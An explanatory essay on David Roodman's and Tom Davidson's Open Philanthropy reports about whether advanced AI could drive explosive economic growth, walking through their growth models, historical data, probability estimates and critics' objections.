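# The Open Philanthropy reports on AI and explosive economic growth by David Roodman and Tom Davidson

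## What the two reports asked, and the growth economics they rely on

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman, and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), by Tom Davidson, are studies of how fast the world economy might grow in the coming decades. Each man wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Roodman fitted a mathematical model to 12,000 years of world output and found that the fitted curve reaches infinity around 2047. Davidson then asked whether advanced artificial intelligence could push world growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate, before 2100. He put the chance at about 30%.

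Neither author came from academic growth economics. Roodman has a mathematics degree from Harvard and later spent twenty years at two research institutes, the Worldwatch Institute and the Center for Global Development, where he worked on microfinance, debt relief and aid. According to Coefficient Giving's *David Roodman*, he now red-teams research, looking for weaknesses in studies the funder might rely on when making grants. Davidson studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, taught science in a British comprehensive school and worked as a data scientist before joining Open Philanthropy in January 2020. He is now at the research organisation Forethought. Several growth economists, including Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, commented on his drafts.

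### Why a funder wanted the answer

Open Philanthropy funded many causes and had to rank them. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), it has helped its main backers, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away more than four billion dollars, to causes including malaria vaccines, housing reform and farm animal welfare. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, announced in 2016 that the risks of advanced AI would become a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called the kind of AI he had in mind "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Most readers thought this meant something much milder. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, responded by charting six measures of human well-being and power across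 recorded history. The industrial revolution changed those measures far more than the Black Death or either world war did.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Roodman and Davidson, defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product (GWP, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year) grow by about 20–30% a year. She estimated about a 50% chance of it arriving by 2050 and 80% by 2100, but warned that her estimates were still "very much in flux".

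Open Philanthropy's grants depended on those estimates. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra told Daniel Filan (2021) that if transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within ten to twenty years, Open Philanthropy would spend more on AI than on other threats to human survival, and more on such threats than on its other causes. It could also place narrower bets, since the institutions and types of AI system that mattered would probably already exist. If transformative AI were forty to eighty years away, she thought slower work would look better, such as reaching high-school students, or parents whose children might go into AI research 25 or 30 years later, instead of current machine-learning researchers and doctoral students.

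An 80% chance of an upheaval on that scale is an extraordinary claim, and Davidson's report is in large part a check on it. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on GWP, so economists could challenge her forecast. Strong economic reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would also be reasons to doubt that transformative AI in her sense will arrive by then, however capable computers become. She modelled the computing power needed to train a system roughly on a par with a human who works remotely. Her forecast also relied on a separate belief that such a system, widely copied, would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Davidson examined that belief, but he asked only whether economics gives a good reason to dismiss the possibility, so one can answer "no" and still think such growth unlikely.

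### What 30% a year would mean

Davidson defines "explosive growth" as GWP growth above 30% a year. In the appendix on his probabilities, he uses a stricter definition, which requires GWP per person to grow faster than 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100. Both definitions use a threshold at the top of Cotra's range, so growth of 22% a year would be transformative by her definition but not explosive by his.

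An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in 2.6. Ten years of 3% growth make an economy a third larger. Ten years of 30% growth make it almost fourteen times as large, compared with about nineteen times after a century at 3%. Davidson (2021), in the plain-language companion piece *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, illustrated the difference with past technologies. Britain and the United States took from about 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983, cost about 10,000 dollars and offered half an hour of talk time. By 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken four years at ten times the speed. Davidson does not require every field to speed up equally, since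 fundamental physics could continue at its present pace if other areas made up the total. He also does not assume that the result would be good for people.

A steady 30% a year would still be exponential growth, just as a steady 3% is, because the doubling time stays fixed. Growth in Roodman's model is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, and the argument depends on this difference. Take an economy of size 100 that grows at 1% a year, compounding continuously. It reaches 200 after 69 years, 400 after another 69, and 800 after 69 more. Now suppose the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does, so that it is 1% up to size 200, then 2%, then 4%, then 8%. The doublings now take 69, 35, 17 and 9 years. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of them takes less than 140 years in total. On paper, the economy passes every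 finite size by then, which cannot happen under exponential growth.

### Two histories of growth

Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. On a logarithmic scale, it makes a nearly straight line, and the Great Depression is the only large departure from it. Economists often use the US to represent the frontier, meaning the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes. Extending the line to 2100, and adding a little for population growth and for poorer countries catching up, gives what Davidson calls the "standard story". He also uses the label for forecasts that growth will slow markedly or rise to 4%.

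Roodman's figures for total world output go back to 10,000 BCE and look nothing like a straight line.

| Annual growth of world output | First exceeded | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 5000 BCE | about 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | 1400 | about 230 years |
| 3% | shortly after 1900 | about 23 years |

The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took some 6,400 years and the second took about 500. If that pattern continues, another tenfold rise, to 30%, should follow fairly soon. Davidson calls forecasts of this kind the "explosive growth story". Three dates are too few to predict when the rise will come. The second interval was roughly a thirteenth of the first, and if the third had shrunk by the same factor, world growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s. A serious forecast needs a curve fitted to the whole series, which Roodman supplied.

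One of the two histories also measures income per person in a rich country, while the other measures total world output. For most of the past, world output rose mainly because there were more people. The economist Robert Lucas wrote in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Industrial Revolution* that living standards three hundred years ago were much the same in all economies and had changed little over time. So the early part of the acceleration in output came mostly from faster population growth.

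Some of the conflict depends on the year the data start. Davidson found that US income per person curves upward when the series begins in 1650, with growth rising through the nineteenth century, but the curve disappears when it begins in 1870. English output accelerates if the series begins in 1300 or 1700, but from 1800 onward a constant growth rate describes it well. The older figures are also rough, and Davidson accepts that world growth may have been about constant between 5000 BCE and 1500. As a rule of thumb, he relied on the standard story for the next few decades, since its data are newer and better, and gave the explosive growth story more weight the further ahead he looked. Based on the two trends alone, he would not have ruled out explosive growth by 2100, but he would not have expected it either.

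### Inputs, ideas and returns

To get further than this one needs some account of why economies grow. Economists usually treat production as a recipe that combines a few inputs. Capital is machines, buildings, computers and other durable equipment. Labour is the workforce. Technology is knowledge of how to use the other two; as Roodman puts it, the know-how to make a smartphone and not the phone. (Many models add human capital, the skills that make a worker more productive.)

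An input is endogenous if the model explains how it changes, and exogenous if the economist supplies its values from outside the model. Capital is nearly always endogenous, because people save part of what the economy produces and spend it on new machines. Labour is exogenous if, for example, a forecaster uses the United Nations' population projections. Davidson also uses a narrower term, "accumulable", for an input that increases as a result of higher output. Capital is accumulable, but labour is accumulable only where people turn extra output into extra workers, for instance where food is scarce and a better harvest means that more children survive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the word in the same way, for labour that people can increase by reinvesting output.

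One might expect capital to be enough. Machines make output, output pays for machines, and round it goes. The model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, still the textbook starting point, explains why this loop runs down. In its usual form

$$Y = K^{\alpha}(AL)^{1-\alpha}$$

where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour and *A* technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, each extra machine adds less than the last if nothing else changes. Davidson's illustration is laptops: the first billion go to the workers who can use them best, but after ten billion there is hardly anyone left to sit at the next one.

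In a made-up example, α is one half, *AL* stays at 100, and each year people invest 20% of output and 5% of the capital stock wears out.

- With a capital stock of 100, output is 100. Investment of 20 outruns wear of 5, and the stock grows by 15% a year.
- With a stock of 400, output has only doubled, to 200. Investment is 40, wear is 20, and growth is down to 5%.
- With a stock of 1,600, output is 400. Investment and wear are both 80, and growth stops.

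Investing a larger share of output would raise the stopping point but not remove it. A Solow economy keeps growing only because of improvements in technology and growth in the workforce, both of which come from outside the model. If technology improves by 2% a year and the workforce grows by 1%, the stopping point rises by 3% a year and the economy eventually grows at the same rate. Income per person then grows at 2%, which is close to the American record. But the 2% is an assumption the economist supplies. Roodman says that Solow in effect built constant growth into his model, and Davidson concludes that forecasts to 2100 based on such models support steady growth no better than the raw trend does.

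Treating technology as exogenous also implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast it innovates, which Roodman finds implausible because richer societies spend more on research. Paul Romer and others therefore rebuilt the models so that they explained technological change. This work is called endogenous growth theory, and *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes it as an attempt to close the gap between measured economic performance and the earlier models' predictions.

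The central observation of Romer's 1990 paper was that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not prevent anyone else from using it. Two factories cannot use the same machine at once, but ten thousand can use the same solar panel design. If the world built a copy of every factory and staffed it with an equally skilled workforce, output would double without any new inventions, because the new factories could use the existing designs. If technology doubled as well, each factory would also get more out of its workers and machines, so total output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

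Growth can accelerate only if the increasing returns come from inputs that can be accumulated, so that extra output is reinvested in them. Even then, very steep diminishing returns in research could prevent acceleration, if each new discovery took far more effort than the last. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to raise every input to 2. Twice the workers, skills and machines, used twice as effectively, produce 4 units of output. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so each input rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, from 4 to 36. Another round raises each input to 42 and output to 1,764.

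If technology stays at 1, the same economy produces 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth. The faster series also depends on the assumption that extra output keeps producing extra workers, just as it produces extra machines.

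## Roodman's model of world output since 10,000 BCE

In 1960, decades before Roodman's model, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population over the previous two thousand years. In their curve, the percentage growth rate rises with the number of people. They reasoned partly that people copy one another's inventions, so a bigger population has more to copy. Extended forward, the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date Roodman takes to be partly a joke. The forecast soon went wrong, since world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then halved.

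In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer did a similar, more careful analysis, using population estimates going back a million years and a model in which people produce technology and technology feeds people. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, interpreted similar figures differently. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes world output since two million BCE as three phases of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each phase has a steady growth rate, and growth speeds up only when a faster phase overtakes a slower one. Hanson extrapolated that output would double in days or weeks in the next phase.

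### The figures

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his report, Roodman (2020) modelled output instead of population because he thinks output better indicates how much a society can innovate. Each figure in his series is estimated population multiplied by estimated income per person, in 1990 dollars.

| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person | World output (billions) |
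|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78 |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 |

The early rows are largely conjecture. The $400 is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, which Roodman applied to everyone alive in 10,000 BCE. The population figures before 1500 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly conceded that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky. For dates that Maddison did not cover, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. This gives the wrong answer for the Black Death, when his income figure drops from $551 to $541 although historians think European incomes rose.

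Roodman allowed for some of this. He took margins of error from a database built for climate modelling, which shrink from ±100% in 10,000 BCE to ±75% in 1 CE, ±25% in 1700 and ±1% in 2000. He gave the oldest figures about a third as much weight as the newest.

### The equation and the date

Without the random part, and ignoring depreciation, the model is

$$g = sY^{B}$$

where *g* is the growth rate of world output, *Y* is its level and *s* is a constant. The exponent *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. (Kremer had found 1.22 for population up to 1960.) Any value above 0 sends output to infinity in a finite time.

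How long that takes is easy to work out, because under this equation the quantity 1/*g* falls by exactly *B* every year. When it reaches zero, growth is infinite. So the wait is

$$T = \frac{1}{B \times g}$$

Round *B* to a half and take a growth rate of 7%. Then 1/*g* is about 14.3, it falls by 0.5 a year, and it runs out after roughly 28 years. Counting from 2019, that is 2047, which is Roodman's date. (With the unrounded *B* the shortcut gives about 26 years, a little less than the 28 in his full model.)

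The world economy grew by about 3% in 2019, but the fitted equation assigns a growth rate of 7% to an economy of its size, $73.6 trillion. If growth starts from 3% instead, output takes nearly 70 years to become infinite, which moves the date to the 2080s. The model's earlier date therefore depends heavily on treating the slow growth of recent decades as a temporary deviation that will end at once.

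### Adding chance

History is not a smooth curve, and a shock in one century affects the next. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, if growth depends on size. Kremer's method attached a separate error to each interval between two dates and so could not follow a shock forward. Roodman borrowed a tool from finance, the stochastic calculus, which adds a small random push at every instant:

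$$dY = (sY^{1+B} + \delta Y)\,dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\,dW$$

The first term is the growth equation written as an amount of output instead of a percentage. The second, with δ, lets the economy's productive capacity decay, as when people forget a technique. In the last term, *dW* is the random push and σ sets its size. Roodman chose the square root because it makes the equation solvable, and he admits it may misstate how random history was.

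Roodman had hoped that adding chance to the model would make infinite output merely possible, but it remained almost certain. In ten thousand simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles, which is a good fit. One simulated history explodes by 3000 BCE, others have not exploded by 5000 CE, and the median date is 1527. Simulations starting from the actual output of 2019 give a median of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of never exploding is about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>, but this figure assumes that the equation is right and will stay right, so it does not measure how confident anyone should be about the future.

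The choice of data matters more than the ±16 suggests.

| Data used | *B* | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

Roodman "mildly" prefers the last row because it leaves out the period before language, when inventions may have spread no faster than the descendants of their inventors, and smooths out short-term fluctuations that could lower *B*. Those are decent reasons, but the yearly version pushes the date back by 26 years.

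He also checked whether errors in the ancient figures could be driving the result. Dividing the oldest ones by 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, moved the date to 2050. Multiplying them instead moved it to 2043. This is reassuring about a consistent bias in one direction, but much less so about errors that vary from date to date, which could create or hide an acceleration. More awkwardly for the model, stopping the series in 2000 gives a median of 2031, so the next 19 years of data pushed the date back by 16 years.

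### Where the fit fails

In a stricter test, Roodman fitted the model only to data from before a given year, then calculated the percentile of that year's actual output among the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though the data used for fitting by then included the start of the industrial revolution. The percentiles since 1990 have all been low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly, with no runs of high or low values, and a formal test for such runs rejects the model.

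The industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower. Roodman shows that his equation performs much better than plain exponential growth, but that alternative assumes a single constant growth rate for twelve thousand years, which hardly anyone would defend. He did not compare his model with the serious alternative, in which the growth rate jumped once or twice.

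### Several inputs, and a collapse

This model represents the whole economy with a single number. Roodman also built a version with separate inputs, which follows the same principle as his example in which output goes from 1 to 4 to 36. In that version, technology, capital, population and human capital each receive a fixed share of output (for example, 25% for capital and 2.5% for research), and each shrinks a little every year through wear, death or forgetting.

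Roodman started this economy with plenty of people and very little of the other three inputs. When those three began at 0.03117, output stayed almost flat for a very long time and then rose to infinity around 1800. When they began at 0.03107, the economy decayed and never recovered. If output feeds back into every input, constant growth is possible only by coincidence.

In Roodman's model, growth can be explosive even if ideas get harder to find. The parameter φ describes how existing technology affects further discovery. He set it at −0.5, so each time technology doubles, a dollar of research yields about 30% less new technology. With his other numbers unchanged, growth remains explosive for any φ above −9. American figures for 1930 to 2015, which he adapted from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, suggest a φ of about −3. The margin between −3 and −9 depends on extra output producing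 extra people. If population does not respond to output, the same formula puts the limit at about −1.6, and growth would not be explosive at the American figure.

In another run he added natural resources, which renew slowly and are used up by production. The renewal brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then the booming economy destroys the resources faster than they recover, and output falls to zero. The run is a poor forecast of environmental collapse because nobody in the simulated world reacts to what is happening. But it shows that an accelerating-growth model doesn't have to end in infinity, which critics might otherwise give as a reason to reject such models.

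Roodman does not believe output will be infinite in 2047. The curve puts output at $500 trillion in 2037 and about $30 quadrillion at the start of 2046, but real inventions take time to spread, and the energy reaching the economy from the sun and the earth's interior is limited. He takes the infinities as a sign that a system which grows faster as it gets bigger is unstable, and might spike, plunge or do both. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of a spike.

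Roodman later commented on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay that disputes the historical evidence. He argued that giving his model even a little weight in a conventional forecast makes the expected value of future output infinite and raises the odds of extreme outcomes. The point about the odds is fair, but any model that allows infinite output would make the expected value infinite, however badly it fitted the past.

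### Was growth accelerating before the industrial revolution?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, wrote nearly all of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) before Roodman's report came out. He accepted that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition from a slow-growth regime to a fast-growth one fits at least as well. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all trace to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Roodman's figures for that period come from the same atlas that Kremer used.

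The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, defended continuous acceleration but conceded that the evidence from before 1500 is fragile, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of 1 CE could overturn it. In Roodman's table, population grew by about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.064% a year from then to 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if 252 million people were alive in 1 CE instead of 168 million, which is well inside the ±75% margin, the two rates become 0.041% and 0.037%, and growth no longer accelerates.

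Christiano's main argument was about the period after 1500, where the data are better. Growth rose over several centuries, and a model with a few phases of constant growth fits that badly. Such a model also has more adjustable parameters than a simple curve, so it should fit better, and a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

Roodman also replied to Garfinkel. He pointed out that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether growth rises in proportion to output, the case where *B* equals 1, while any *B* above 0 leads to a singularity. He was quite open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over. But he did not think that episodes make the future less extreme. If each of Hanson's phases is much faster than the last, the phases after the next one would arrive within days of each other, which again amounts to a singularity.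 He had seen no simple theory that generates such episodes, and wanted to find a way to simulate them.

Some of the older evidence weighs against Garfinkel's view. Kremer compared five long-isolated regions and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Davidson counts this as evidence for the feedback between people and ideas. The probability of a perfect match by luck is only 1 in 120, although the result shows that larger populations invented more, not that world growth was speeding up all along. Davidson notes that most research on very long-run growth emphasises a structural change around the industrial revolution, but he thinks the feedback probably matters too. Karnofsky reached a similar view in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog Cold Takes, calling the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with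 acceleration.

Garfinkel seems to have the stronger argument about the period before 1500, where the figures are too unreliable to support firm conclusions. That removes much of the reason to treat *B* as a constant of human history. It does not rule out another jump in growth, and as Davidson says, anyone who wants to rule one out has to explain why growth sped up in the past but will not do so again.

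### Correcting for slow recent growth

Even someone who accepts the accelerating trend has reason to doubt the date Roodman's model predicts. In the model, slow growth in one period affects growth in the next only through the size of the economy, so growth should return to 7% immediately. In reality, slow decades tend to follow slow decades. Davidson built his "growth multiplier model" to see how much this matters.

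His model divides history into periods in which GWP grew by a factor of 1.6. It divides the average growth rate in each period by the rate in the period before to get a multiplier. If growth went from 2% to 3%, the multiplier is 1.5. To project forward, the model draws one of these historical multipliers at random, applies it to the current growth rate, runs the economy at the new rate until GWP is 1.6 times larger, and then draws again. Recent multipliers are more likely to be drawn. An observation from 1820 has 53% of the weight of one from 2000, and an observation from 3000 BCE has 23%.

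In Roodman's model, the median first year of growth above 30% is 2043, a few years before output becomes infinite. The chance of such growth is 10% by 2034 and 90% by 2065. In Davidson's version, the median is 2093 and there is a 15% chance that such growth never happens, but the chance of it by 2036 is still 10%.

The new median is easy to check roughly by hand. In the past, growth rose by about 40% on average each time GWP doubled. At that rate, growth that starts at 3% in 2019 passes 30% after seven doublings. These last about 23, 17, 12, 8, 6, 4 and 3 years, or 73 in all, which leads to 2092. Most of the wait comes in the first two or three doublings, which Roodman's model skips by starting at 7%.

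Davidson thinks his correction goes too far. In his model, a slow period holds down growth in every later period, but he would expect some return to the older trend. He says he does not take the precise figures seriously, and he thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models.

He also tried giving old data less weight. At his most extreme setting, an observation from 3000 BCE counts for 0.1% as much as one from 2000 CE. Growth still accelerates in the long run, although the median date moves later by a further 34 or 190 years, depending on how he divides up the periods. The forecast of acceleration therefore does not depend on guesses about the Bronze Age. This only partly answers Garfinkel, because a single great transition between 1700 and 1950 would also leave rising growth rates in the data that Davidson kept.

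The feedback depends on extra output leading to extra people, but since about 1880 rising incomes in rich countries have gone with smaller families. Davidson considers this the central problem, and neither model accounts for it. He deliberately left it out of the growth multiplier model, so even the 2093 date assumes that the old feedback still works.

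## Davidson's argument that AI could make growth accelerate again

Davidson's answer to the problem of shrinking families is that AI could do what extra people used to do. The argument has four steps.

1. Until about 1880, more output led to more people and so to more ideas, and growth accelerated.
2. Smaller families then broke that loop. Extra output made people richer but no longer more numerous, and growth stopped accelerating.
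3. AI that can do people's work, in research as well as production, would be labour that money can buy. People could spend extra output on more of it.
4. Output would then increase the supply of labour again, and growth would accelerate as it did before 1880.

Davidson imagines Google announcing tomorrow that it has robots able to do any human job for less money. The labour supply would then be humans plus robots, and the stock of robots would grow through investment, like any other capital. He calls this scenario an extreme fiction, and uses it because it is easy to put into a growth model.

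The doubts about ancient population figures weaken the first step of Davidson's argument. They weaken his forecast less, because models built only to explain growth since 1900 also produce explosive growth once machines can replace workers.

### Did smaller families end the acceleration?

Research may have become harder. Charles Jones used ten thousand years of data to estimate φ, a parameter that is lower when new ideas are harder to find, at 0.5. Twentieth-century US data from Bloom and colleagues imply a value of about −2. If growth stopped accelerating because research became harder, a new supply of workers might not make it accelerate again.

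Davidson checks this with a simplified version of Roodman's several-input model:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{\beta} W^{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

*W* is a fixed supply of land, and a fixed share of output pays for research. Growth accelerates if

$$\alpha + \beta > \frac{-\phi}{1-\phi}$$

where the left side includes only the inputs that people can accumulate. With φ at −3, the figure that fits the American data in this model, the right side is 0.75. Capital and labour together come to about 0.9 and pass. Capital alone comes to about 0.4 and fails.

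A 1% improvement in technology illustrates why. Output rises by 1% at first. People reinvest some of the gain in capital and labour, which raises output by another 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, for a total of 10%. Research spending also rises by 10%. With φ at −3, it takes only 4% more spending to keep technology improving at its old percentage rate, so technology speeds up. If only capital responds, output rises by 1%, then 0.4%, then 0.16% and so on, for a total of about 1.7%. That is less than the 4% needed, so growth can continue only if the workforce expands for some other reason.

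So at today's φ, whether growth accelerates depends on labour, even though ideas are getting harder to find. Capital alone is enough to make growth accelerate whenever φ is above −0.67. The limit in Roodman's full version is lower, at −1.6, because people there also accumulate human capital. Roodman's method gives a φ of 0.2 on data from 10,000 BCE and −1.3 on data from 1000 CE. If φ had stayed at 0.2, growth in this model would have kept accelerating after families shrank, so both smaller families and harder research would have been necessary to stop it.

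Davidson replies that 120 years without acceleration are strong evidence against such a high φ in modern times. He also points to models by Jones and Kremer in which only people do research, and smaller families are enough to end the acceleration for any φ below 1. He seems right that harder research could not have ended the acceleration alone, because capital and labour together pass the test at all these estimates, and his forecast depends only on that point.

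### AI as a kind of machine

The same conclusion can be reached without any ancient history, by treating AI as capital. What matters then is how well machines can stand in for workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Give machines and workers equal weight, and a standard formula for output is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

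At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of *K* times *L*. Here is what one worker produces with more and more machines:

| Machines | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

When σ is 0.5, output can never exceed 2, because someone has to operate the machines. When σ is 2, output is roughly proportional to the number of machines, and the worker hardly matters. The threshold is 1, above which capital can raise output without limit even if the workforce never grows. Having σ above 1 is a weaker requirement than having a perfect robot, since it may still take a very large number of machines to replace one person.

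At exactly 1, automation can still help by giving machines a larger role. Davidson takes a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, adds land to make it more conservative, and finds that growth accelerates if

$$\frac{b}{1-a} > 1 - \phi$$

where *a* is capital's exponent in production and *b* its exponent in research. The American data translate into a φ of −2 here, because this model has a different research equation, so the right side is 3. Capital's share of income, the usual estimate of its exponent, was about 40%, which makes the left side 0.67. It would reach 3 only if capital's share rose to 75% in both production and research. Davidson thought this unlikely within a couple of decades but possible by 2100. He gave the threshold limited weight because it disappears in models where σ can differ from 1.

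If σ rises above 1 in both production and research, AI can do the work of labour as well as capital. Both exponents are then around 0.9, and the left side rises to 9. If σ rises above 1 only in research, the left side is at most 1 and growth does not accelerate. If it rises above 1 only in production, growth increases, but land prevents it from increasing forever.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) surveyed models of this kind in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Korinek, who is at the University of Virginia, had both reviewed a draft of Davidson's report. They judge that σ is at most 1 today. They are more confident than Davidson that automating production would be enough, because their basic case leaves out land. In that case, machines that build machines produce exponential growth even if technology does not improve. If the machines also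 improve, their number might double in the first year and triple in the second. The effects of automating only research are less certain.

Adding land makes a large difference. With land's share at 5%, Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production raises capital's share from 33% to 95%, and growth from 1.5 times the rate of technological progress to 20 times. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth therefore rises from 1.5% to a steady 20%, which is still short of explosive. Exceeding 30% in this version requires faster technological progress, which is why automated research matters so much to Davidson's case. In an older model by Hanson, however, where the productivity of computers doubles every two years, full automation raises growth from 4.3% to 45%.

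Trammell and Korinek also argue that full automation doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough. As long as someone can build a machine that does all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. The argument gives no date for full automation, and it assumes that wages keep rising until then.

All these models unrealistically treat work as uniform. Davidson gives most weight to models that divide the economy into separate tasks. In those models, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Keeping growth higher requires continually automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, and keeping it accelerating requires automating a rising fraction. Displaced workers also have to move smoothly to the remaining tasks. His rough conclusion is that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of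 tasks in production, in research and in putting new technology to use.

### Is the result trivial?

The economist Samuel Hammond thinks these models prove very little. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he calls the explosion a "trivial consequence" of removing labour from the equation. Output then depends only on things that output can buy. If capital's exponent is slightly below 1, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. He makes the same criticism of *Explosive growth from AI automation*, where growth explodes with an exponent as low as 0.68.

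He is right that assuming AI can replace workers in everything, including research, already assumes most of the conclusion. But the result can hold with an exponent below 1. With φ at −3, any combined exponent above 0.75 is enough, and that calculation already accounts for a fixed supply of land and for research getting steeply harder. The 0.68 comes from the same formula with φ at −2.1.

Davidson points out that models which explain technological progress, rather than taking it as given, usually produce steady exponential growth only if some parameter has one exact value. If the value is slightly different, growth either rises without limit or dies away. The economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that this holds for a wide class of models. So in theory, growth of 2% a year forever is at least as strange a prediction as an explosion. Davidson found one serious exception, a 2020 model by Pietro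 Peretto in which new firms absorb the extra research and so keep growth steady. He doubted it, partly because it implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms.

Hammond's point about research is better. American research productivity halves every 13 years, and he expects the returns to extra research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time. The figure of −3 for φ comes from a century in which the number of researchers grew by a few per cent a year, and nobody has observed what happens when it grows a thousandfold in a decade. If φ fell below −9, growth would stop accelerating even with AI workers.

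### How he reached 30%

Davidson built his probability from a few judgements. He first estimated a 45% chance that by 2080 someone would develop a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do anything a top-quality human could do while working remotely. He chose 2080 because in his models growth could take a few decades to climb to 30%, though he suspected it would take only years. He combined three sources to reach the 45%.

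| Evidence | Chance by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's framework, as he read it | 50% | 0.7 |
| Surveys of AI experts | 45% | about 0.15 |
| His own earlier report, based on historical analogies | 15% | about 0.15 |

Davidson then gave an 80% probability that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth. He started from his 80% confidence in theories where ideas drive growth, raised this to 90% because some other theories imply the same result, and lowered it back to 80% because all of these theories might fail in a world where machines can replace everyone. Finally, he gave a 75% probability that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, though he admitted he had done "very little research" on this.

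$$0.45 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.27$$

Davidson also assigned a 2% chance to explosive growth without a virtual worker, for instance through computer emulations of human brains. This adds about one percentage point to the total, which he rounded to 30%.

His full forecast is for growth in world output per person.

| Outcome this century | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | 30% |
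| Above 5% a year for more than twenty years, but never explosive | 8% |
| Average of 1.5% to 5% a year | 25% |
| Average below 1.5% a year | 40% |

(The figures add up to 103% because of rounding.) Davidson therefore thought slower growth was the most likely single outcome. He based this on semi-endogenous growth models, in which ideas get harder to find and steady growth needs an ever larger number of researchers. As these models imply, research effort grew exponentially over the twentieth century while income per person grew only at a constant rate. The United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply, so the number of researchers should grow more slowly, which would slow income growth too. Davidson gave this explanation of recent growth a probability of about 75%. It also explains why his forecast is so spread out, since the same models predict stagnation without AI workers and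 explosive growth with them.

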